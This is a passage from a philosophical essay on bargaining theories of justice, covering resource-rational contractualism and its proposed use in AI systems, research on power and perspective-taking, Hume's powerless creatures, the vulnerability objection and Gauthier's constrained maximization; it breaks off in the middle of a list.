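*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) places virtual bargaining within a broader theory. Contractualism holds that people with different values can decide what to do by asking what they would agree to under suitable conditions. Here, a contract is an agreement that self-interested agents join freely because each expects to do better than with their best outside option. Finding the ideal agreement takes time and information, so people use approximations that require less of both, which is why the theory is called "resource-rational".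 They can imagine the bargain in detail, ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or follow a rule that an earlier bargain produced. Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method with the highest expected value after subtracting the resources it uses. They measure value as the product of everyone's gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution.

One of their examples is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Suppose Marta wants her party to run late and can't reach her neighbour Tom beforehand. Continuing until midnight is worth $60 to her, and the lost sleep would cost Tom the equivalent of $20. If she gave him something worth $40, each would be $20 better off than if the party ended at ten. Continuing until 2 a.m. is worth $80 to her and would cost him $70, so splitting the gain evenly would leave each only $5 better off. Marta can therefore predict that they would agree on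 midnight and a $40 gift. On an ordinary Tuesday, when another half hour of music is worth perhaps a dollar to her, this calculation isn't worth the trouble, so she turns the music off at ten.

After a few such parties, the street might adopt a rule that midnight is fine if the host makes it up to the neighbours. People could then follow the rule without calculating anything, and return to the imagined bargain for unusual cases. Levine and colleagues think people interpret many rules this way. People might read an "emergency vehicles only" sign as allowing an ordinary car carrying medical staff who are needed inside, but not an ambulance whose driver is paying a social visit.

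Virtual bargaining explains where a rule's content could come from better than it explains why people blame those who break it. If Marta keeps the music on until two, Tom can complain that she broke terms she would have accepted, but she never accepted them. On Margaret Gilbert's account of joint commitment, each party must openly express readiness to commit, and in a virtual bargain nobody does. The theory still needs to explain why people treat an imagined agreement as binding.

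The terms of an agreement also depend on what happens without one. Suppose the town has no noise rule and Tom has no way to stop the party, so without a deal it will run until two. Ending at midnight would now cost Marta $20 and save Tom $50. The same method predicts that Tom would give Marta $35 to stop at midnight, which leaves each of them $15 better off than with no deal. Marta understands Tom as well as before, and the party ends at the same time, but now he pays her. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion, deception or manipulation. That would rule out threats, but Marta has a better outside option without having made one.

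### Animals, future people and AI systems

Critics of the theory have pointed to animals and future generations. A hen can't make or refuse an offer, and people born in 2150 can't withhold anything from us. The farmer already has the hen's eggs, so mutual benefit gives him no reason to include her in a bargain, even if someone could imagine one on her behalf that counted her gains along with his. Many people nevertheless think it is wrong to mistreat hens, and the theory has to explain that judgement in some other way.

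One suggested change is to centre the theory on impartial deliberation instead of bargaining. Levine and colleagues mention alternatives to mutual benefit, including the standard that nobody could reasonably reject the result. Either change could extend the theory to the hen and the people of 2150. But the theory would then no longer explain moral thinking by what self-interested agents gain from each other, and it would need another explanation of why people deliberate impartially.

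Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems use resource-rational contractualism too. Self-driving cars and lending algorithms already face decisions in which people's interests conflict, and a system can't consult everyone affected by each one. It could follow rules in familiar cases and simulate a bargain when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. The method would also limit what a user could make the system do to other people, since the system would check whether those people would accept it.

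Levine and colleagues tested four language models released in 2025 on 240 cases that an AI system might encounter, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it is out of reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a bargain gave the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to reason from rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. When the models first had to choose between the two methods, they tended to use rules for easy cases and chose bargaining more often for hard ones, so both their accuracy and the length of their answers fell in between.

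These results show that instructions can change how a model reasons about such cases. They are weaker evidence about whether the answers are morally right, because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and used the bargaining solution to decide the correct answers to the hard ones.

The motive also has a different source in this proposal than in the evolutionary story. Marta looks for terms Tom would accept because he can complain if she doesn't. An AI system of this kind would look for acceptable terms because its developers had trained or instructed it to. That could work even if the system needed nothing from anyone, but the people affected would be relying on that training or instruction rather than their own bargaining power.

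### Whether power weakens the habit

If people model those they depend on, they should pay more attention to their superiors than to their subordinates. The psychologist Susan Fiske argued in 1993 that they do. As Overbeck and Park (2001) summarise her argument, a boss has many employees to keep track of, while each employee probably has one boss. In her account, employees also depend on the boss for pay and assignments, but the boss's results do not depend on them. Fiske therefore expected bosses to rely on stereotypes about their employees.

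Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported the best-known experiments on this question in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). In one, participants drew a capital E on their foreheads. The experimenters had led some of them to think about having power, and these participants were more likely to draw the E facing the right way from their own viewpoint, which made it backwards to anyone facing them.

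In another experiment, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. They then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant recommended by a friend and wrote to the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way to know. The students rated how sincere the friend would find the message, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. The average was 3.74 in the powerful group and 4.84 in the powerless group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.41). The powerful group had apparently forgotten that the friend didn't know the meal was bad.

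Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people and found almost no difference. The averages were 3.75 and 3.80, or 0.03 standard deviations apart, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10, entirely below the original study's interval. Researchers have tested the drawing task less thoroughly. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried it in person and with online samples from the United States and Britain. The result was in the predicted direction only in the American online sample. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, and its confidence interval, from 0.55 to 1.33, is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

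Defenders of the original result can point to problems with how the experiments made people feel powerful. Galinsky co-wrote *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017), which argues that the effects of recalling an episode of power depend on how easily the memory comes to mind. Ebersole's team checked whether the effect varied with how much people wrote and found that it did not, though length is only a rough guide to ease. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* adds that experimenters don't control how people remember the episode. Someone who dwells on its circumstances may start the next task already thinking about other people's minds. Both problems are reasons to distrust the method in the original experiments as well as in the replications.

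Research with other methods doesn't show that powerful people are generally worse at understanding others. People of higher socioeconomic status do better on standard tests of reading emotions. Overbeck and Park found that people given a powerful role remembered more of what others had said than people given a weak one. In live conversations, people assigned a higher position have been less accurate about their partners, but flaws in those studies' methods leave the result in doubt. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 1,712 results from 269,534 participants and found good support for the theory that power makes people more attentive to rewards, more cheerful and less inhibited. A person with all of these traits could still accurately judge what a subordinate is thinking.

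There is better evidence that rank affects attention. In conversation, higher-ranking people look at their partners relatively less while listening and more while speaking, although rank doesn't affect how much people look at each other overall. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* also cites a brain-imaging study in which people of lower social status showed more activity in regions involved in thinking about minds. Subordinates may therefore be trying harder to understand their superiors, but neither finding shows that they understand them better.

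Powerful people also seem to try harder to read others when their own position is at risk. In *Are the powerful really blind to the feelings of others?*, leaders who had received their role unfairly, or whose role didn't suit their personality, were quicker to notice anger appearing on a face. They also recognised anger in their subordinates more accurately, while the subordinates were better at recognising fear in their leaders. Anger can mean that an attack is coming, and a leader with a weak claim to the job has reason to watch for one. This fits the idea that people attend to whatever could affect them, and suggests that feeling powerful matters less than what someone stands to lose.

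Almost all participants in this research had only a little more power than someone else, often for less than an hour. We can therefore infer little from the results about an agent that needed no one and that nobody could threaten.

### Understanding without regard

The weak might be no better off even if power left people's understanding of others intact. A swindler needs to know what his victim believes and wants, but he gives the victim's interests no weight. Research on bullying also shows a difference between understanding people and caring about them. Children who bully others are about as good as other children at working out what people think and feel, but they have somewhat less empathy, with correlations between bullying and empathy of −0.11 to −0.22. Children who defend victims tend to score higher on both understanding and empathy.

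Thinking about someone's point of view does not reliably produce concern either. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, pooled experiments in which people were told to imagine how a suffering person felt, and found that the instruction did not significantly increase their concern. Perhaps most people already felt some concern without being told to. Longmire and Harrison (2018), in *Seeing their side versus feeling their pain*, analysed 304 samples to separate the effects of perspective-taking and concern in the workplace, and found that both make people more supportive. So understanding someone's point of view can help, at least among people who have other reasons to get along.

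Dependence gives an agent a reason to go beyond predicting another agent to something more like regard for it. A hunter who needs a willing partner has to find terms the partner will accept, so the partner's interests affect what he does, whether or not he cares about them. If he doesn't need the partner's consent to get what he wants, he can use what he knows about the partner to work out where the partner keeps his food. A more capable agent may therefore know exactly what terms a weaker one would accept and have no reason to offer them.

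The weaker party may also be unable to model the more capable one. A chess master can often predict a beginner's next move, but the beginner sees the master's moves without seeing what they prepare for. This imbalance makes cheating harder to detect, and it makes virtual bargaining harder because the two parties have to arrive at the same terms separately.

The retaliation threshold shows how much that matters. Suppose a partner who follows Trigger notices each act of cheating only with probability *q*. A cheat then gets *T* every round until the partner notices, and *P* after that. Comparing this with steady cooperation, which pays *R*, gives

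δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / ((*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

A cheat's expected loss from retaliation is proportional to its dependence, *R* − *P*, times the chance of detection. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5 if the partner always notices cheating, 0.8 if it notices one time in four, and about 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. The threshold is also about 0.91 for a party that is always caught but could do almost as well alone, with a *P* of 2.8. An agent that can hide nine tenths of its cheating therefore has as little to fear from retaliation as one that has lost nine tenths of its dependence, even if it still needs its partner just as much.

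Greater ability can therefore weaken restraint even when the parties' need for each other and capacity for harm stay the same. The weaker party's best protection would be a way to make the abler one easier to read, such as witnesses, written records or the openness about intentions that the philosopher David Gauthier relied on. Wanting to understand a superior isn't enough. Humphrey observed that people try to bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice, and feel grateful for or slighted by what it does, because they are used to dealing with partners who respond. They could make the same mistake with an agent they can't read, and take its behaviour for an answer to their offers when they have had no influence on it.

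## Hume's powerless creatures and people who cannot contribute

Most of the weaker parties described so far could respond to bad treatment, for example by refusing a deal, leaving or finding allies. In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species that could do none of these things. The creatures live among human beings and can reason, but are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist us at all. However badly we provoke them, they can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment".

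Hume concluded that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it, and only our compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them. He did not call this arrangement a society, because he thought a society requires some degree of equality, and here one side would command and the other obey.

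### The test of usefulness

Hume wanted to show that justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property and promising, comes entirely from its usefulness to the public. He imagined changing one feature of human life at a time and asked whether such rules would still have a use. If nature supplied everything without work, nobody would need to divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody now claims to own the air. If everyone cared as much about others as about himself, neighbours would not bother to mark the boundaries between their fields. At the opposite extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, whoever owned it before. A good man who falls among ruffians must likewise arm himself with any sword he can find.

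Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce more of them. People favour themselves and their friends, but they can see the advantage of fair rules. Philosophers call such conditions the circumstances of justice, and Hume's example of the powerless creatures adds rough equality of power to them. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that this condition was missing from Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, which listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness.

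Some philosophers reject individual items on the list. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, argues that social justice might still apply among people with no moral flaws, which casts doubt on the idea that enough goodness would make it unnecessary.

The powerless creatures raise a different problem for Hume's test. He called justice "totally useless" in their case, but it would be extremely useful to them, since it would stop us from taking their things. He explained that "no inconvenience ever results" from using a power so firmly established, which can be true only for those who hold the power. So either Hume didn't include the creatures in the public whose good he had in mind, or a rule counts as useful only if it benefits those it restrains.

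### Justice and humanity

Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, argues that Hume saw "humanity" as more than optional kindness. In the *Treatise*, a father has a duty to care for his children, and a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of what he does not need to people in want. The law in Hume's time required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants, and Hume may have seen this as a legal version of the same obligation.

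On Sugden's reading, a duty of humanity can be as strict as a duty of justice, but the two come from different feelings. People naturally feel sorry for a hungry child. They have no such feeling about repaying a rich miser, and approve of it only because they see the value of a general rule that people repay their debts.

Justice and humanity also require different things. A master who feeds one of the creatures well and never hits it, but takes every ornament it makes, may be treating it gently. He also breaks no rule of justice, because the ornaments were never the creature's property. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) describes justice as holding among those who are vulnerable to each other, and humanity as governing how we treat those to whom we are not vulnerable. She thinks humanity gives the creatures too little protection, because people can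 feel for any suffering being but tend to act only for those close to them.

### Animals, Native Americans and women

According to Hume, human beings stand in exactly this relation to animals, though he left open how far animals can reason. He was more cautious about Native Americans. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over them "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them, and led Europeans to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the Europeans were wrong about the relation.

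Sugden finds it hard to know how Hume would have shown that the Europeans acted unjustly as well as inhumanely. One possible answer is that Native Americans could fight back, as many did, so they were never like Hume's powerless creatures. But this answer has the ugly implication that the conquerors would no longer be acting unjustly once nobody could resist them.

Hume also wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery and denied them all property. He thought that men acting together are strong enough to maintain this tyranny anywhere, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance through persuasion and charm and win a share in the rights of society. This differs from the strategy of Boehm's foragers, who combined against a strong man. Hume's remark implies that the power relevant to justice includes influence as well as physical force.

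Baier thinks Hume had women in mind throughout the passage and added the condition of equality because of them. In the *Treatise*, Hume had explained why society imposes special duties of chastity on women, partly by arguing that men will support children only if they can tell which ones are theirs. This raised the question of whether women were parties to the conventions that imposed these duties or men had made the rules for them.

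Baier also notes that children make no laws, yet the laws that adults agree on can give children rights. She therefore suggests a charitable reading of the passage, on which Hume means only that the powerless cannot count on the conventions of the powerful to protect them. The powerful could still choose conventions that protect the powerless.

Philosophers disagree about who would count as one of Hume's creatures. According to Zagorac, Martha Nussbaum thinks Hume's conditions for justice exclude women, animals and people with disabilities. She rejects those conditions and proposes a different basis for justice. Simon Hope replies that Hume wrote of another species, and that no such gap in power exists between human beings. Brian Barry points out that all of us would be in the creatures' position if we met a species with sufficiently advanced technology. On Zagorac's account, Barry thinks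 Hume would then have to say that justice lapses even among human beings. That seems too strong, because we could still hurt and help one another, and would still have a use for rules among ourselves about anything the other species left us.

### Equal power or mutual need

Hope also takes rough equality of power to be a sign that human beings depend on one another. If he is right, the creatures fall outside justice because we don't need them, and their weakness matters only indirectly.

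The two readings differ on the case of a master who needs his servants' work but can always force them to do it, because he depends on them but they have no power over him. Hume's creatures could easily be in the servants' position, since they obey our orders, and he still denies them justice. This supports the reading that power is what matters.

In another of Hume's thought experiments, dependence matters separately from power. He imagined people who could each survive and reproduce without help, and who had no dealings with one another. He thought such a solitary being would be incapable of justice and, since it cared only for itself, would put itself first on every occasion "to the utmost of his power". He did not suggest that some of these beings were stronger than others. In the *Treatise* section *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume also begins from human neediness, saying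 that nature has given people countless wants and very limited means of satisfying them.

Hume's cases all fit the condition that justice is useful only when each party can give or withhold something the other wants, whether help or peace. Even solitary beings who didn't need each other's help would gain from a truce if they could raid each other's stores, which is presumably why Hume supposed that they had no dealings at all. Needing the other party isn't enough to make justice useful if one side can simply take what it needs. The creatures fail the condition because they can neither refuse us their labour nor threaten us. The being that could take the foragers' meat whenever it liked differs from both the masters and the solitary beings, because it needs nothing that only the foragers can supply but is free to raid them.

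Hume used the same idea to explain how justice spreads. A family first adopts rules for itself, then several families unite and extend the rules to their whole society, and then separate societies begin to trade. The boundaries of justice grow with "the force of their mutual connexions". This account is encouraging for strangers who have something to offer each other, but it gives no reason to expect justice to reach anyone who has nothing to offer.

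### Whether Hume held a theory of mutual advantage

Barry and Nussbaum treat Hume as a theorist of justice as mutual advantage. In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Hope (2010) disagrees with both, arguing that Hume's account of when justice has a point does not include this view of what justice is.

Salter (2012), in *Hume and mutual advantage*, argues that Hume used mutual advantage only to explain how the institutions of property and promising began. Hume explained separately who falls within the scope of justice, how much each person gets, and why anyone has a duty to be just. Salter therefore denies that Hume's theory excludes people with serious disabilities or justifies seizing land from defenceless peoples. He thinks the usual reading makes Hume a defender of the kind of theory Hume most wanted to refute.

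*The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* (Cruise 2020) offers another interpretation, in which justice comes from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way we would approve of from what Hume called the general point of view. This standpoint corrects for each person's own interests and attachments, so an observer who took it up might well disapprove of a convention that suited the strong and left the weak at their mercy.

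These readings fit the *Treatise* better than they fit the passage about the creatures. Salter can say that Hume's story about mutual advantage concerns the origins of justice, but in the later book Hume limits its scope, saying that we would lie under no restraint of justice towards creatures who could not resist us. Sugden avoids the problem by taking Hume's theory from the *Treatise*, which he considers the deeper work, although Hume asked readers to treat the *Enquiries* as the definitive statement of his views.

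### Rawls's conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls adopted Hume's circumstances of justice, including the condition that nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else. His principles of justice are those that people would choose in an "original position", where none of them knows their own talents or place in society, so bargaining power does not decide what people get. He denied that giving each person what their threats could win them was a conception of justice.

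Rawls nevertheless treats society as a fair system of cooperation, and he postpones the question of people who cannot cooperate. In passages that Sugden quotes, Rawls sets aside "for the time being" temporary illness and permanent disabilities so severe that a person cannot be a cooperating member of society in the usual sense. He adds that we should not expect any account of justice to cover every case of right and wrong. In a 1980 paper, he assumes that every citizen cooperates fully throughout life and that nobody has unusually costly medical needs.

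Postponing the question of severely disabled people can affect the answer, because by then the others have already chosen the basic principles without them in mind. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, describes two proposals by Cynthia Stark. One keeps Rawls's assumption in the original position but drops it at the next stage, when the parties design a constitution. In the other, from *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark argues that Rawls's Kantian commitments support including the vulnerable. Taylor (2014), in a thesis also called *The Circumstances of Justice*, goes further and rejects the standard accounts in Hobbes, Hume and Rawls because of whom they exclude.

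In a chapter titled *The Circumstances of Justice*, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that the standard conditions are not sufficient for justice, because they can all hold in a prisoner's dilemma or in Hobbes's state of nature, where justice is impossible. One of his own conditions is that the parties could settle on any of several good conventions by contributing to a cooperative surplus.

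The conditions may not be necessary either. Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, uses an illustration based on John Stuart Mill to argue that rules about who is entitled to what can benefit everyone even if people's ends do not conflict and their power is very unequal. If justice has a point wherever such rules would benefit everyone, it doesn't require rough equality.

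Suppose two doctors both want only to cure as many patients as possible with a limited supply of a drug. If each takes from the other's shelf whenever she thinks it best, neither can plan her treatments, and some patients get only half a course. A rule giving each doctor control of her own shelf would cure more people. One doctor might be able to overpower the other easily, but she would gain nothing by it.

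A case like this shows that a strong party can have a reason to respect a weak one's entitlements without fearing her. The reason depends on the strong party wanting something that the rule helps to achieve. The foragers may face a stronger being that wants their meat for itself, and a rule that gives them the meat would not help that being get it.

### The vulnerability objection

People who cannot contribute to the cooperative surplus present the same problem as Hume's creatures, but they are real. They include infants, some old people with dementia, and people with severe disabilities from birth. If justice consists of rules from which every party gains, and the others lose more than they gain by including these people, then justice seems to give these people nothing. Critics say that a theory with this result cannot be a theory of justice. Philosophers call this the vulnerability objection,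 and according to Eriksson (2024), many have considered it the most serious objection to the theory. Many people find it deeply unjust that someone must live in misery, or depend on the changing goodwill of others, only because of an illness or disability. David Gauthier, who derived morality from rational bargaining, accepted that such people fall outside it.

Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, explains that the vulnerable in this sense include more than the few people who can contribute nothing, because the theory excludes anyone who adds less to the surplus than they need to take out. A person can also contribute by leaving others alone, as when a musician stops practising so that her neighbour can play. Someone is vulnerable in a second way if they could not disturb others even if they tried, so nobody has a reason to offer them anything in return for restraint.

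In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf replies that the objection relies on an assumption the theory does not need. This assumption, which he calls the Contribution Requirement, is that only those who contribute to the surplus are owed a share of it. The theory does need a rule that people who could contribute but refuse lose their share, since otherwise everyone would be tempted to refuse. But that rule does not apply to people who cannot contribute, because they have not refused, so the contributors can give them a share without encouraging anyone else to refuse.

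### Vanderschraaf's provider-recipient game

Vanderschraaf uses a game, which Eriksson describes in detail, to show that self-interested people could follow such an arrangement. The game has no fixed end. In each round, the players meet in new pairs, and chance assigns their roles. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other player. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole good. An inactive recipient can do neither and receives whatever the provider gives. Most players move between all three roles, much as most people are sometimes healthy and sometimes ill, but a few are always inactive recipients.

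Under the proposed convention, players are innocent as long as they have offered half to every innocent partner they have provided for. A player who offers an innocent partner less becomes guilty.

| Your role | Your partner | What the convention tells you to do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Innocent, active or inactive | Offer half |
| Provider | Guilty | Offer nothing |
| Active recipient | Innocent provider | Accept |
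| Active recipient | Guilty provider | Refuse, even if the offer is generous |
| Inactive recipient | Any provider | Nothing, since you cannot act |

People who are always inactive never provide anything, so they can never become guilty, and every innocent provider must give them half.

A provider gains nothing in the current round by giving half to someone who cannot refuse. The practice can still pay over many rounds, because it works as insurance. Square-root utility makes a convenient illustration. Suppose the good has size 1, and that receiving an amount *x* is worth √*x*, so that the first portion is worth more than the last. The whole good is then worth 1, and half of it is worth about 0.71. A provider who shares with an inactive partner gives up 0.29, while an inactive recipient who gets half instead of nothing gains 0.71. Let *p* be how often someone provides for an inactive partner,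 and *q* how often they are inactive themselves. A rule of sharing with inactive partners benefits that person if

0.71*q* ≥ 0.29*p*,

so *q* must be at least 0.41 times *p*. Someone who provides for inactive partners in 100 rounds gains from the rule if they are inactive in at least 42 others.

Eriksson reports, from Vanderschraaf's analysis, that a person who provides only when their partners are inactive still benefits from equal sharing if that person is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. The condition above gives the same threshold if the person has only these two roles.

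The result depends on how quickly the good loses value as people get more of it. If half of it were worth half as much as the whole, people would have to be inactive at least as often as they provided for inactive partners. The insurance is most valuable for necessities such as food, because going without them is much worse than having a little less.

A party that is never in need gains nothing from this insurance, because its *q* is zero. It loses 0.29 every time it shares with someone inactive. The other players might still make it share by punishing it. Suppose it provides in every round, and a fraction *f* of its partners are active. By always sharing, it gets 0.71 a round. If it refuses an inactive partner, it gets 1 in that round but is guilty from then on. Active recipients will destroy whatever it produces, but inactive ones can't stop it from keeping everything, so it averages 1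 − *f* in later rounds. Sharing is at least as good for it if its discount factor satisfies

δ ≥ 0.29/*f*.

If half its partners are active, the threshold is about 0.59. If 30% are active, it is about 0.98, and below about 29% no discount factor is high enough. The inactive are therefore safest with a powerful provider when many other people can hurt it and are willing to do so on their behalf. If nobody can destroy what the provider makes, *f* is effectively zero and the threat disappears.

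An active recipient who punishes a guilty provider by refusing a generous offer also loses her own share. As Eriksson describes the rules, she would stay innocent if she accepted, so a selfish recipient would be tempted to do so. The group could solve this by treating anyone who accepts such an offer as guilty too. As long as everyone shares, nobody has to carry out the punishment, but a provider who doubts that the others would do so has less reason to share.

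### Leaving out the permanently inactive

Eriksson accepts the game's important finding that people who contribute unequal amounts can all gain by sharing equally, provided each of them is sometimes in need. Contributors also do better by sharing with everyone than by giving nothing to anyone inactive. But she objects that they would do better still by excluding only those who are permanently inactive, because fewer people would then share the same surplus.

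The gain from excluding permanently inactive people might be small. Suppose they make up one person in twenty. Everyone else then provides in about 53 rounds out of 100, about five of them with a permanently inactive partner. With square-root utility, a contributor gets about 70.7 points over 100 rounds if they and their partners always share. If the group let everyone refuse to share with permanently inactive partners, each contributor would get about 72.3 points, or 2% more, and purely self-interested people have no reason to turn down even that small gain.

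The threat of punishment doesn't settle the matter, because the group could use it to enforce either rule. Players could count as guilty if they refuse any innocent partner, or only if they refuse one who will one day provide. Eriksson says that with the right punishments, self-interested people can sustain almost any behaviour. The theory therefore needs to explain why they would choose to punish those who neglect the permanently inactive, when all contributors would be better off with a rule that didn't require sharing with them.

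Some philosophers answer that severely disabled people do contribute. Whether an impairment stops someone from working depends partly on how a society designs its buildings and jobs. A person who cannot walk may do excellent work in a place with ramps, and Stephen Hawking made great contributions to physics. Eriksson agrees but points out that self-interested people would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the cost. Other philosophers suggest that disabled people contribute by trusting people, which makes a society more trusting. She replies that anyone can do that, and that disabled people are no more alike in this respect than other people.

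A less comfortable answer is that vulnerable people might give affection to those who provide for them, or might have a claim to help because a provider loves them. Eriksson objects that their survival would then depend on being lovable to the right people. Someone who had to keep a provider feeling loved in order to eat could not complain if that provider mistreated them. Many disabled people also outlive the parents who loved them.

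Another proposal is that everyone who obeys the law contributes by doing so. But others have little reason to give anything in return for the obedience of someone who could do little damage even by trying. And if people get only peace in return for obeying the law, those who cannot work won't get food by obeying it.

Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf can drop the Contribution Requirement only by adding the moral assumption that people deserve a share as long as they contribute what they can. She finds the assumption attractive but thinks it belongs to a different kind of theory. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier on similar grounds, for assuming that the parties respect certain property rights before they bargain.

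She is more hopeful about using mutual advantage to explain where our intuitions came from. In the distant past, working out who was permanently disabled, who would recover and who could help in other ways may have taken more attention than it saved. People who shared with anyone in need would then have done as well as those who kept track of who could contribute. This could happen with the 2% in the example, because sorting people brings little benefit when few of them are permanently inactive. This explains the intuition, but it gives a selfish person today, who can easily tell who is permanently disabled, no reason to act on it.

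### Mutual aid and the extension of a rule

Sugden considers a simpler model based on a practice among British workers before the welfare state. When one member of a group was too ill to work, the others took up a collection. In each period of the model, one randomly chosen worker falls sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers lose their good standing by failing to contribute to someone in good standing, and regain it the next time they make a required contribution. The group helps only those in good standing. The group could also include a few people who fall ill like everyone else but can never contribute, and treat them as always in good standing. The practice remains stable if there are not too many of them.

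For example, suppose one person in a group of ten can never contribute. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the sick person. Over ten periods in which each person is ill once, each of the other nine receives eight contributions, worth 24, and makes nine, for a net gain of 15. If the group excluded the person who cannot contribute, each of the nine would make one fewer contribution, for a net gain of 16.

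Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the relationship between the nine and the tenth is not mutually advantageous. Two self-interested farmers might agree to help with each other's harvest, but neither would agree to help someone who could never help in return. Sugden thinks people could include the tenth person for other reasons. Once they are used to the rule that everyone who is not sick should contribute, it is a small step to add "if they can". It would also be inhumane to refuse such important insurance to someone who cannot contribute through no fault of their own.

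His account also helps to explain how a convention becomes a norm, which the models of unfair bargaining did not. When everyone expects the collection to include the tenth person, a worker who refuses to pay harms her and frustrates an expectation that she had good reason to hold. She resents this, and the others, who follow the rule themselves, sympathise with her. Sugden argues that this shared resentment makes people regard the rule as a moral obligation. The victim needs no power of her own, but she does need bystanders who take her side. The resentment of Hume's creatures would therefore make no difference unless some of the masters shared it.

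Sugden does not mind whether we call the resulting duty one of justice or of humanity. He asks what more anyone could want if everyone follows the rule and blames those who break it. A critic might answer that the vulnerable also want to know that it would have been unfair for the group to leave them out.

### Three versions of the objection

In *The silver bullet*, von Platz (2022) argues that Vanderschraaf's game does not answer the objection that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. The game shows that justice as mutual advantage can include concern for the vulnerable in some situations, but finding more such situations would not answer the objection.

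Van Schoelandt thinks critics have conflated three different complaints. The first is that rules of mutual advantage cannot possibly protect the vulnerable, which a single example such as Vanderschraaf's game is enough to refute. The second, which von Platz makes, is that these rules do not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes that the theory cannot guarantee it, so its defenders have to argue that a conception of justice does not need to. The third is that the rules will probably not protect the vulnerable, and Eriksson's argument about the permanently inactive supports this complaint.

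Whether protection is probable depends partly on facts about a society, including how many people can contribute and why others cannot. Van Schoelandt sees this as a subject for further research. Sleeping people can neither contribute nor retaliate, but hardly any society thinks they lose their claims to justice. The theory can easily explain why, presumably because sleepers wake up. It also requires insurance companies to pay people who fall ill after buying a policy, since everyone gains when people keep contracts. Neither explanation covers a person disabled from birth, who has never had a chance to buy insurance and will not recover.

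Vanderschraaf thinks the real danger is that the theory includes too much rather than too little. Once we drop the Contribution Requirement, nothing in the theory limits its benefits to disabled human beings, and a society might have to extend them to embryos and some animals as well. But his argument that contributors can include those who cannot contribute does not show that they must, and this applies to animals as much as to people.

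Receiving the benefits of justice is also different from having a claim to them, a distinction Van Schoelandt sets aside. A man who has never been able to work might receive half of every good because the contributors had promised each other to provide it. If they all released one another from the promise, they would break no duty to him, because they owed the sharing only to each other. He would be much better off than Hume's creatures, but he would still depend on other people's permission for what he had.

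## Agreement between rational agents who can read each other

David Gauthier accepted that people who cannot contribute fall outside the morality he described, because he wanted a morality that would bind agents who care nothing for one another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that such agents would keep fair agreements even when nobody could punish them for cheating, because other people can partly tell who is inclined to cheat and will avoid those who are.

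Gauthier had described the problem two decades earlier in *Morality and Advantage* (1967), which imagines two nations whose disarmament pact is a prisoner's dilemma. A prudent nation keeps the pact if each can see what the other does, because cheating would restart the arms race. But if they can cheat in secret, two purely prudent nations both stay armed and miss a benefit they both want.

### Choosing how to choose

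The solution in *Morals by Agreement* is for agents to choose a disposition that governs their later choices. A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves it best at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it takes to be constrained too, as long as the terms are close to fair and it can expect to benefit. It treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. A Trigger player cooperates for the sake of later rounds, but a constrained maximizer will cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

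Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, explains that such agreement requires people to be able to change how they make decisions. They must also be "translucent", meaning that others have a reasonably good chance of telling which disposition they have. Sensible people restrain themselves only with partners they expect to do the same. Those who really are disposed to restrain themselves are more likely to look that way, so they get more chances to cooperate.

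Whether those chances are worth having depends on how well people read each other. Let successful exploitation be worth 1, mutual cooperation *u*″, no cooperation *u*′, and being the victim of exploitation 0, with *u*″ greater than *u*′. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Two probabilities describe how readable people are:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
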